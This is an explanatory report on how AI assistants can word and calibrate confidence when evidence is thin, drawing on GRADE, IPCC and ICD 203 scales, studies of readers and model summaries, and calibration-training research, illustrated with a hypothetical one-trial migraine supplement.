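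A research note from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Partly because of that estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

ICD 203 doesn't forbid judgments based on one source or cap analysts' confidence in them. Analysts have to describe the source, including its access to the facts, its motives and whether anyone has validated it. They also have to separate what the source reported from what they infer and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their view.

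The same word can mean different things in the two probability scales:

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". In GRADE, "likely" indicates moderate certainty rather than a probability range.

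Here is how each system might describe the migraine supplement:

| System | Possible wording | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | The supplement may reduce migraine days. | How likely that is, and that there is only one trial |
| IPCC | Limited evidence, from one trial, indicates that the supplement reduces migraine days. | How likely that is |
| ICD 203 | There is a roughly even chance that the supplement reduces migraine days. Our confidence in this judgment is low because it rests on one trial of 60 people. | What "low" means, since the directive doesn't define confidence levels |

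The IPCC and ICD 203 differ most over thin evidence. The IPCC would withhold a likelihood, while ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid a difficult judgment just because it might prove wrong. ICD 203's approach suits an assistant better in most cases, because "limited evidence" alone is little help to a user who has to decide about a supplement. But the assistant needs some basis for its estimate. It has a prior and a trial result for the supplement, but may have neither for a village that appears in one anonymous blog post. In that case, it should follow the IPCC and only describe the evidence.

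### How readers understand words and numbers

People attach very different probabilities to the same words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews decades of research and identifies five expressions that people interpret similarly enough for a standard scale: very likely, likely, possible, unlikely and very unlikely. People interpret negative expressions less precisely than positive ones. Language models translate such words into numbers much as people do, but their prior beliefs about a statement distort the result.

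Giving a number doesn't always make an answer clearer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An assistant can prevent most of this confusion by saying what the number refers to, as in "a 45% chance that the supplement works" rather than "confidence: 45%".

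Readers respond to uncertainty when a model expresses it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance, so the text left out most of the available information about the models' reliability.

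In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. When the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. Readers' own answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning is therefore more useful if it comes with a place to check the answer.

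Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and its uncertainty, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Five paragraphs about the migraine trial could make a user more confident than two sentences would, even if most of the extra text listed limitations.

Warren and colleagues found weaker effects in a much larger experiment. They showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a medicine dose. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. Some versions carried a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Not many sources list these same instructions".

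On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. The gap was small, but it was as large as the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Most people interviewed had said they preferred percentages, yet percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any design in the experiment. Low trust isn't necessarily a fault, given how many of the answers were wrong.

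### Whether a model's words match its confidence

Readers who take a model's wording seriously benefit only if the wording is accurate. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when the test was whether it would abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a numerical score, where it tended to give the top score whatever the situation.

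Training can apparently remove most of that disadvantage for numbers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models trained to state their confidence as a number did slightly better than models trained to put it into words. The choice of format can then depend on the reader, since words feel more natural and numbers are more precise.

Even a perfectly honest model can't express its confidence more accurately than its confidence signal allows. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gathers results from several studies in which such signals mostly separate right factual answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. In one example, reducing a model's errors from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of its correct answers.

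Another reason to describe the evidence as well as the likelihood is that users can check the evidence. They can look up the registration number and confirm that there was one trial with 60 participants, but they can't inspect the calculation behind "45%".

### How summaries broaden a finding

An assistant can leave out a finding's limits without adding a false number. In one trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, were better than placebo at improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo.

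The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: from a specific group to a whole category ("patients in the trial" to "patients"), from past to present tense, and from a finding to a recommendation. On 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% already had a broad conclusion of this kind, the results for five of the models were:

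| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the abstracts. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced those odds by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could instead add a hidden instruction to summarize results in the past tense.

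The models also did worse than people. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Those experts were writing for other experts, so the gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with a university press office.

A broad conclusion isn't always wrong; for example, "aspirin thins the blood" can be stated without a sample size. The study measured whether summaries made broader claims than their sources, but didn't check whether other evidence would support those claims. With a single unreplicated trial, though, there is no other evidence.

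All ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones can still go beyond their sources. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. The summaries scored worst for unsupported claims and second worst for factual accuracy among six aspects of quality, and the three models had broadly similar patterns of scores.

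Some of the overstatement may start in the papers themselves. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that papers tend to state their main result more strongly in the conclusion than in the discussion, and warns that a model that can read only abstracts may sound too certain. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, but it is still sensible for an assistant to read the migraine paper's discussion section before describing what the trial found.

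Wording affects how widely readers think a finding applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, gave 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees, and two models. Each conclusion appeared as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and hedges lowered them by 0.30.

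When asked for the best way to report a significant finding, 64% of human participants chose "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare general statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement in 52% of its runs, often because it was direct and easy to understand. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were closer to the human ones. An assistant's default style may therefore seem overconfident to most readers.

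### Rules for wording thin evidence

The three systems and the studies of readers support a few working rules.

1. Give the number and kind of independent sources. "One randomised trial of 60 adults" is as easy to read as "some research" and much more informative. The rule works outside medicine too, as in "One profile in the local newspaper reported that the mayor trained as a pilot."

2. Say that no replication turned up, and where the assistant looked. "I found no second trial in PubMed" tells the reader how far to rely on the search. "Nobody has replicated it" claims more than a search can establish. An assistant that hasn't searched should say so.

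3. Attach each caveat to the claim it qualifies. If an answer lists four migraine treatments and ends with "evidence is limited", the reader can't tell whether that applies to one of them or to all four. GRADE's summary tables avoid this by giving a separate certainty rating, with reasons, for each outcome, according to HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a health-information network's digest of the last Core GRADE papers.

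4. Keep the past tense and the people studied. "Adults who took the supplement had fewer migraine days" reports a result. "The supplement reduces migraine days" extends that result to everyone, including children and people who already take another medicine. The past tense can mislead as well, since one participant in the study by Peters and colleagues pointed out that "was effective" might suggest the treatment no longer works. Mentioning the trial ("in the trial, adults who took it had...") removes that reading.

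5. Keep the finding apart from the advice. HIFA's digest notes that in Core GRADE, evidence of low or very low certainty leads to conditional recommendations. The equivalent for an assistant is "you could try it if...", with the conditions spelled out.

6. Say what would change the assessment. For the supplement, a larger trial could move the estimate from 45% to about 93% or 15%. "A trial of about 400 people would probably settle it" is more useful than "more research is needed" because it tells the reader what to watch for.

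### Three answers about the migraine supplement

Suppose a user asks whether the supplement helps with migraine. The assistant has read all five documents, searched PubMed and the ClinicalTrials.gov register, and found no second trial. An overstated answer might be:

> Yes, this supplement reduces migraines by two days a month. Several sources confirm the benefit, including a peer-reviewed journal and two news outlets. It's a good choice for anyone who gets migraines.

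"Yes" presents as settled a claim that has a 45% chance of being true. The second sentence turns an average from 60 people into a property of the supplement. It also leaves out the interval of 0.2 to 3.8 days and doesn't account for the winner's curse. "Several sources confirm" counts one trial several times. The last sentence turns a finding into a recommendation and extends it from adults in a trial to "anyone".

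The same evidence can also disappear under hedges:

> Some research suggests that this supplement might help some people with migraine, but more studies are needed. Like any supplement, it could have risks, so it's a good idea to talk to a healthcare professional.

The answer contains no obvious false statements, but its first sentence would fit any migraine treatment, so the user learns nothing about this one. "Some research" doesn't make clear that there is only one trial, and "might possibly" hedges the same claim twice without giving a reason for doubt. "Results may vary" could suggest that several trials disagreed. "Still evolving" implies that more research is under way, when the assistant found none. The user still doesn't know the result, its size or what to ask the healthcare professional.

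A well-judged answer could be shorter than the evidence behind it and still include what the user needs:

> It may help, but only one small trial has tested it. In that trial, adults with migraine who took the supplement had about 2 fewer migraine days a month than those on a placebo. With only 60 people, the real difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 4 days. The news stories are all about this trial, and I found no second one in PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov. I think there's a roughly even chance that it works, and a larger trial could easily change that estimate. The trial was too small to rule out uncommon side effects, so I suggest asking a pharmacist before trying it if you're pregnant or take other medicines. I also wouldn't stop a treatment that's working.

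The first sentence answers the question in GRADE's wording for low certainty and gives the reason, so a reader who stops there has the most important caveat. The second keeps the past tense and mentions the adults and the placebo. The third attributes the uncertainty to the number of people and explains the interval in plain language.

The fourth sentence corrects an impression the user may have picked up from the news and shows where the assistant searched. The fifth gives the likelihood in words because a figure of 45% would look too exact, given that the earlier estimates ran from 26% to 67% depending on the prior and the allowance for bias. "Roughly even" is consistent with the IPCC's warning because it expresses an estimate here, not a lack of knowledge. The advice comes last and names the people who need to be careful.

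The answer leaves out the fact that the paper has no retraction notice, because including this could make the trial sound more thoroughly checked than it was. If the journal had published an expression of concern, it would belong in the first two sentences of the answer.

A user who wants a one-line answer needs only the trial's size, its result and the fact that the assistant found no replication. A doctor might want the exact confidence interval, the registration number and the GRADE rating.

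### Do caveats cost trust?

Developers may worry that users will prefer an assistant that sounds sure, and there is some evidence for this. Peters and colleagues found that hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower for credibility than general statements, and Warren and colleagues found that low-confidence indicators made answers seem less accurate.

But the kind of caveat matters. In the study by Peters and colleagues, past-tense conclusions scored only 0.05 points higher for credibility than general statements. Of the hedges, people disliked "might" most, and one participant said of a "might" conclusion that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Many preferred "the study suggests" because it reminded them that the finding came from one study. Naming the trial and its size makes this even clearer, although neither research team tested a sentence like "one trial of 60 adults found".

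Trust also changes when users learn whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right, then asked again how much they trusted it. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, so a wrong answer lowered trust about three times as much as a right answer raised it. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after high-confidence indicators (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). People shown high confidence probably started out more trusting, which would explain part of that difference.

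Each participant saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show how trust develops over months of use. Many users will also never find out whether the supplement works, so they may never lose trust in an assistant that overstates the evidence. The better argument for caveats is that some loss of trust is correct, because users should be less confident in a claim that has a 45% chance of being true.

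### Do readers skip them?

Many readers will miss a caveat that appears only in a linked paper, a pop-up or a standard disclaimer at the bottom. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 14 said they always verified what a chatbot told them. One interviewee said she would click on a source but probably not check it if she was in a rush.

The answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues expressed uncertainty in their opening words, which strongly affected readers' judgments. But those readers were paid to judge whether each answer was right, and Warren and colleagues made their participants look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. People who glance at an answer on a phone will probably take in less, so the experiments may overestimate how well caveats work in practice.

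An assistant can make a caveat harder to skip by putting it in the main clause of the claim. A reader can drop everything after the comma in "The supplement reduces migraine days, although the evidence is limited" and still have a complete sentence. In "One trial of 60 adults found 2 fewer migraine days a month", the caveat is the subject, so someone who copies the sentence will usually copy the size of the trial with it.

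## Testing and training an assistant on thin evidence

An assistant can be calibrated on average and still handle thin evidence badly. Suppose it is right 40% of the time when evidence is thin and 90% of the time when evidence is full, and both cases are equally common. If it always says it is 65% confident, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but that confidence is 25 points too high when evidence is thin and 25 points too low when evidence is full. A user asking about the migraine supplement would hear the same 65% as a user asking about a drug tested in thirty trials.

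To detect this, a tester has to ask the same question several times with different evidence and check whether the assistant's confidence changes by the right amount.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, propose a standard of this kind, which they call *evidence-state calibration*. An evidence state is a question together with the evidence that the model has been given. The model's confidence has to meet two conditions:

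- **Calibration.** The model is calibrated in the usual sense across all the evidence states.
- **Evidence sensitivity.** If new evidence raises the model's chance of answering correctly by 30 points, its confidence also rises by about 30 points.

They prove that the squared error in a model's confidence has two parts. For one question with m evidence states, let c be the model's confidence in a state and p its chance of answering correctly. Then

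average of (c − p)² = (average c − average p)² + (sum of d²) / 2m²

where d is the change in c minus the change in p between two states, and the sum covers every ordered pair of states. The squared difference between the averages can be called the level error, and the remainder the change error. In the example above, p is 40% with thin evidence and 90% with full evidence:

| Confidence with thin evidence | Confidence with full evidence | Level error | Change error | Total |
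|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 30% | 80% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.1025 |

The assistant that always answers 65% has no level error, but its answers don't change with the evidence. The assistant that answers 30% and 80% is 10 points too low both times, yet its total error is less than a sixth as large. A developer could fix it by adding 10 points to every answer, but adding a fixed amount wouldn't help the assistant that always answers 65%.

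### Training a model to recognize when it has enough evidence

The same paper introduces SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), a way to train models towards this standard. It has three steps:

1. **Build several evidence states for each question.** For a medical case, every state includes the patient's history, and different states add different combinations of examination, scans and other tests. For a question that depends on three facts, the states contain different numbers of the paragraphs that supply them. Irrelevant paragraphs fill the gaps, so the model can't just count paragraphs.
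2. **Measure how often the model succeeds.** A frozen copy of the model answers each state ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target.
3. **Train the model to predict that share before it answers.** The prompt offers a choice between answering now and seeking more information. The probability that the model assigns to answering now is its confidence.

The training uses a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a model its best expected score when it states the true probability. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, saying 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by bluffing, whereas it can on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". SuffiCE uses a related rule that penalizes confident mistakes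 more heavily.

In tests with four openly available models, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised the AUC by up to 0.16, compared with each model's confidence before training. These Brier scores compare confidence with the share of ten answers that were right, so the usual benchmark of 0.25 doesn't apply. SuffiCE also beat a simpler method that rescales all of a model's confidence levels with one formula, which can correct their overall level but can't change which questions the model is more confident about.

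One of the medical cases concerns a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows that something is blocking the bowel, but only a biopsy identifies the cause. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| Evidence | Correct answers out of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
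| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model was almost certain from the start. After training, its confidence rose sharply only when it received the biopsy result, though it was still too confident when it had only the patient's history.

Questions that depend on a chain of three facts gave a similar result. One asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion. A model has to identify Islam, then Ali, then the arbitrator. Given only the paragraphs for the first two facts, models answered 6% of these questions correctly, but their confidence averaged 71% before training and 16% after. Before training, their confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, whether or not they could now answer. A second news story about the migraine trial could also raise an untrained model's confidence,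 even if it didn't help the model answer.

Training has to include cases with incomplete evidence. Li and colleagues found that a model trained only on cases with all the evidence learned which questions were hard. But it did worse on every measure than a model trained on the full range of states of evidence, even when both had the same number of training steps.

One model can estimate confidence in another model's answers. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict how often Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, would be right. Its Brier scores were at least as good as those of Kimi's own trained estimates. Smaller Qwen models did worse.

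SuffiCE doesn't by itself solve the problem of thin evidence. Every training question had a known answer, while nobody yet knows whether the migraine supplement works. Success also depends on what the model learned earlier, so it can score high even when the documents don't support its answer. The evidence was sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, but the researchers didn't add fabricated studies or disguised copies, so a developer would have to add those to the training states.

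### Weighing experimental results

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how models weigh scientific results. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 more for its main test. The hypotheses are about how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits.

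Each hypothesis comes with up to 16 results from other experiments. If the hypothesis is that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell, the model might see the same drug's effect in another type of cell, a similar drug's effect, and some irrelevant results. It then gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The right answer comes from the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis, and the model never sees that experiment's result.

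| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning, before training | 0.70 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 |
| Ibis0, which states its probability in text | 0.77 | 0.193 |
| Ibis0, which gives its probability as a direct numerical output | 0.82 | 0.177 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time, which is fairly good, but its probabilities were so far off that always answering 50% would have given a slightly better Brier score.

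Igoe and colleagues used proper scoring rules to train several versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they call Ibis0. Even the version that outputs a probability without reasoning first beat both larger models. A version that reasoned first did slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.207.

All the models tended to overreact to single results, as measured by a slope that compares the change in a model's odds with the change the outcomes justify. A slope of 1 is ideal. At a slope of 0.5, a model that multiplies its odds by 10 after a result should have multiplied them by only about 3.2 (the square root of 10). The slope was 0.13 for the untrained Qwen model without reasoning and 0.89 for its trained version, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. Random variation between a model's answers also lowers the slope, so these figures probably exaggerate the overreaction.

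Good overall scores can hide this problem. The version of Ibis0 with the best Brier score had a slope of only 0.41, so an assistant could do well with 16 results and still give too much weight to one small trial.

Calibrated probabilities can also help a model choose what evidence to look for. When the researchers used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative, the first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty about 2.5 times as much as the best one a model picked without the calculation. The researchers also measured uncertainty with Ibis0's own probabilities, which may have favoured this method. When asked to pick an experiment without the calculation, Ibis0 did no better than other models.

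### Why some tests find underconfidence

Igoe and colleagues describe the untrained models as underconfident, while many other studies find that language models are overconfident. The two findings are partly about different things. In EDB-Bio, "underconfident" means that models gave hypotheses too low a probability of being true. If a model gives hypotheses a 10% probability and 35% of them turn out to be true, it is underconfident in this sense, but it is also overconfident that the hypotheses are false.

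The choice of hypotheses may explain some of this. Only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and about 10% of the gene measurements show that a cell needs the gene. Igoe and colleagues chose their hypotheses so that half were true, but didn't tell the models this in the standard prompt. A model that starts from a realistic 9% and sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 should arrive at 28%, while one that starts from 50% should arrive at 80%. A model could therefore weigh the evidence perfectly and still seem badly underconfident.

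The results for genetic variants are consistent with this explanation. Those hypotheses came from a catalogue that mostly lists positive findings, so there was less reason to expect them to be false. Claude Opus 5's average calibration error for these hypotheses was 0.08, compared with more than 0.3 in each of the other two areas. But telling models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and worsened their rankings, so the starting point probably isn't the whole explanation.

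Studies that find overconfidence often ask models about their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), all five models overestimated the chance that their answer was correct, by 20% to 60%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) lists possible causes of overconfidence, including training on human preferences, which can push models towards sounding certain, and training text that contains far more successful answers than failures.

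The difficulty of the questions may matter too. *CogBias* (2026), a paper that tests models, cites research on human judgment showing that people are most overconfident on hard questions. Models also differ. In the SuffiCE study, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6, given the same prompt, were underconfident on all three. An instruction to "be less confident" would help the first model and make the other two worse.

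Training can also teach a model the wrong base rate. A model trained on data where half the hypotheses are true would be too optimistic about untested supplements if only 15% of them work. In the SuffiCE study, a model trained on emergency cases, where it was usually right, was too confident on exam cases. A model trained on exam cases was too cautious on emergency cases, and its Brier score there was worse than before training. Both models still got better at telling which cases they were more likely to get right.

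EDB-Bio gave the opposite result. When Igoe and colleagues left one area of biology out of training, the model's calibration improved in that area but its ranking didn't. They suggest calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses were true in every area. Developers can't assume either skill will transfer, so they should test an assistant on the kinds of questions its users ask.

### Whether models keep track of the amount of evidence

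Even when a model gives the right probability, it may not account for how much evidence supports it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li et al.) tested this by telling models about 64 coin tosses, showing them 16 new ones, and measuring how far their estimates moved. The models saw the first 64 tosses either as a full list or as counts of heads and tails.

If m is the number of new tosses, the amount of evidence that a model credits to the old ones is

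w = m × a / S

where a measures how closely the final estimate follows the share of heads in the old tosses, and S how closely it follows the share in the new ones. For an ideal reasoner, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 16 × 4 = 64.

Getting this number wrong changes what the model concludes. Suppose half of the 64 old tosses were heads, followed by 12 heads in 16 new ones:

| Old tosses count as | Estimate before the new tosses | Estimate afterwards |
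|---|---|---|
| 9 tosses | 50% | 65% |
| 20 tosses | 50% | 61% |
| 64 tosses (correct) | 50% | 55% |
| 151 tosses | 50% | 52% |

Nine openly available models treated the 64 tosses as worth 20 to 53 when given the list, and 9 to 151 when given the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. The wording of the question also mattered, even between two questions with the same answer. The largest model treated the summary as worth 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and 25 when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

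Li and colleagues propose that the models make a new estimate each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. When three of the models wrote out their reasoning first, they counted the old tosses, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether the model was given the list or the summary. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

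Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both the list and the summary as worth close to 64 tosses. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the list. The researchers couldn't turn off Opus's reasoning, so its result doesn't show whether Opus would do as well without reasoning.

### Memory and long conversations

Many assistants condense old conversations into short notes so that they can refer to them later. Suppose an assistant reads the migraine trial and saves "supplement reduces migraine by about 2 days a month". A month later, the user shares a new trial of 400 people that found a benefit of half a day. Weighting the trials by size gives

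(60 × 2 + 400 × 0.5) / 460 ≈ 0.7 days

but the saved note doesn't mention the 60 people. If the assistant gives the two results equal weight, it will say 1.25 days.

The coin study suggests that including the number may not be enough. A summary led some models to change their estimates too much and others too little, so developers can't correct the problem with a single adjustment. Li and colleagues conclude that a saved count helps only if the model uses it in a calculation. For the supplement, a better note would be:

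> One randomised trial of 60 adults (registration number saved) found 2 fewer migraine days a month (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8). Searches of PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov found no second trial. The treatment is about 45% likely to work.

When new evidence arrives, the assistant can combine it with the figures in the note to update its estimate. The registration number also lets the assistant recognize another article about the same trial, and remove the trial from its estimate if the journal later retracts it. The assistant could do none of this if the note contained only "45% likely". The note should also include the date of the search, because "no second trial found" may stop being true.

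In a long conversation, an assistant's own earlier answers can also affect its judgment. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let them reconsider after advice from a second, fictitious model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that agreed with it.

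These were older models answering simple questions. Still, an assistant that has already said the supplement works might defend that answer when nothing new has come up, then give way too easily when a user objects. It would be safer to go back to the list of sources and recalculate its estimate. A user's disagreement should change the estimate only if it comes with new evidence or a good argument.

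### A matched test set

A developer could test many of these skills at once with sets of matched questions. Each set would ask about one invented treatment, using five versions of the evidence. In the table below, every trial reports a benefit of 2 days a month, and the treatment had a 15% chance of working before anyone tested it.

| Evidence | Chance that the treatment works | Change from one report | Estimated benefit if a new 200-person trial then finds none |
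|---|---|---|---|
| One report of a 60-person trial | 45% | n/a | 0.5 days |
| Three copies of that report | 45% | None | 0.5 days |
| Three independent 60-person trials | 95% | Up | 0.9 days |
| One 60-person trial, retracted because the team invented the data | 15% | Down | 0 days |
| One 400-person trial | 95% | Up | 1.3 days |

The probabilities are illustrative. Each small trial has a Bayes factor of about 4.8, and the three independent trials are assumed to share no flaws. Chance is very unlikely to explain a benefit of 2 days in a trial of 400 people, so the remaining 5% allows for an undetected flaw. The last column weights trials by size and does not correct for the winner's curse. An assistant might reasonably start from a different prior, so the direction of change matters more than the exact probability.

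The right probabilities in the table average 59%. An assistant that said 59% every time would therefore be perfectly calibrated across the five versions, but 44 points too high for the retracted trial and 36 points too low for the large one. The pattern that exposes blanket hedging is an answer that barely changes from one version to the next. Other patterns reveal other faults:

| Pattern | Likely fault |
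|---|---|
| Three copies raise confidence as much as three trials | The assistant counts documents |
| The retracted trial gets the same answer as the single report | The assistant ignores the retraction |
| Three small trials raise confidence, but one large trial doesn't | The assistant counts studies and ignores their size |
| The new trial moves every estimate by the same amount | The assistant ignores the amount of evidence |

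Some design details would keep an assistant from passing by taking shortcuts. Every version should contain the same number of documents, padded with irrelevant ones where needed, so that more text doesn't signal more evidence. Some copies should be reworded. An extra version could include a trial retracted only because the team plagiarized its introduction. That retraction should lower confidence very little, so an assistant that reacts just to the word "retracted" would fail. Each version also needs its own conversation, so that the assistant can't see its earlier answers.

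The assistant's confidence should also stay the same when only the presentation changes. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested this using text about financial markets and simulated cases, rewording and reordering some evidence and removing or contradicting other evidence. Probabilities derived from two models' likely word choices stayed largely stable when the wording changed and changed appropriately when evidence was removed or contradicted, but the order of the evidence still affected them. A matched test set should therefore present the documents in several orders.

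The written answer needs its own test, because an assistant could calculate 45% and then write "the supplement works". Readers who haven't seen the documents could estimate from each answer how likely the treatment is to work and how many independent studies support it. If they can't tell the answer about one small trial from the answer about one large trial, the assistant has left out something important.

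With 100 sets of questions, a developer could measure the average effect of adding copies with a margin of error of about 4 points, if that effect varied between treatments with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Tests with invented treatments can show whether confidence moves in the right direction, but not whether 45% is the right level for real supplements. To check the level, a developer needs real findings that researchers later retested, with the new results published after the model's training ended. There are far fewer of these, and they come mainly from fields where researchers attempt replications.

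A developer could also train the assistant on matched questions, rewarding it with a proper scoring rule. The developer should then keep some whole subjects out of the training set for testing. An assistant that has practised on hundreds of invented supplements may have learned the format of the test, so questions about local officials or machine-learning papers would be a better check.
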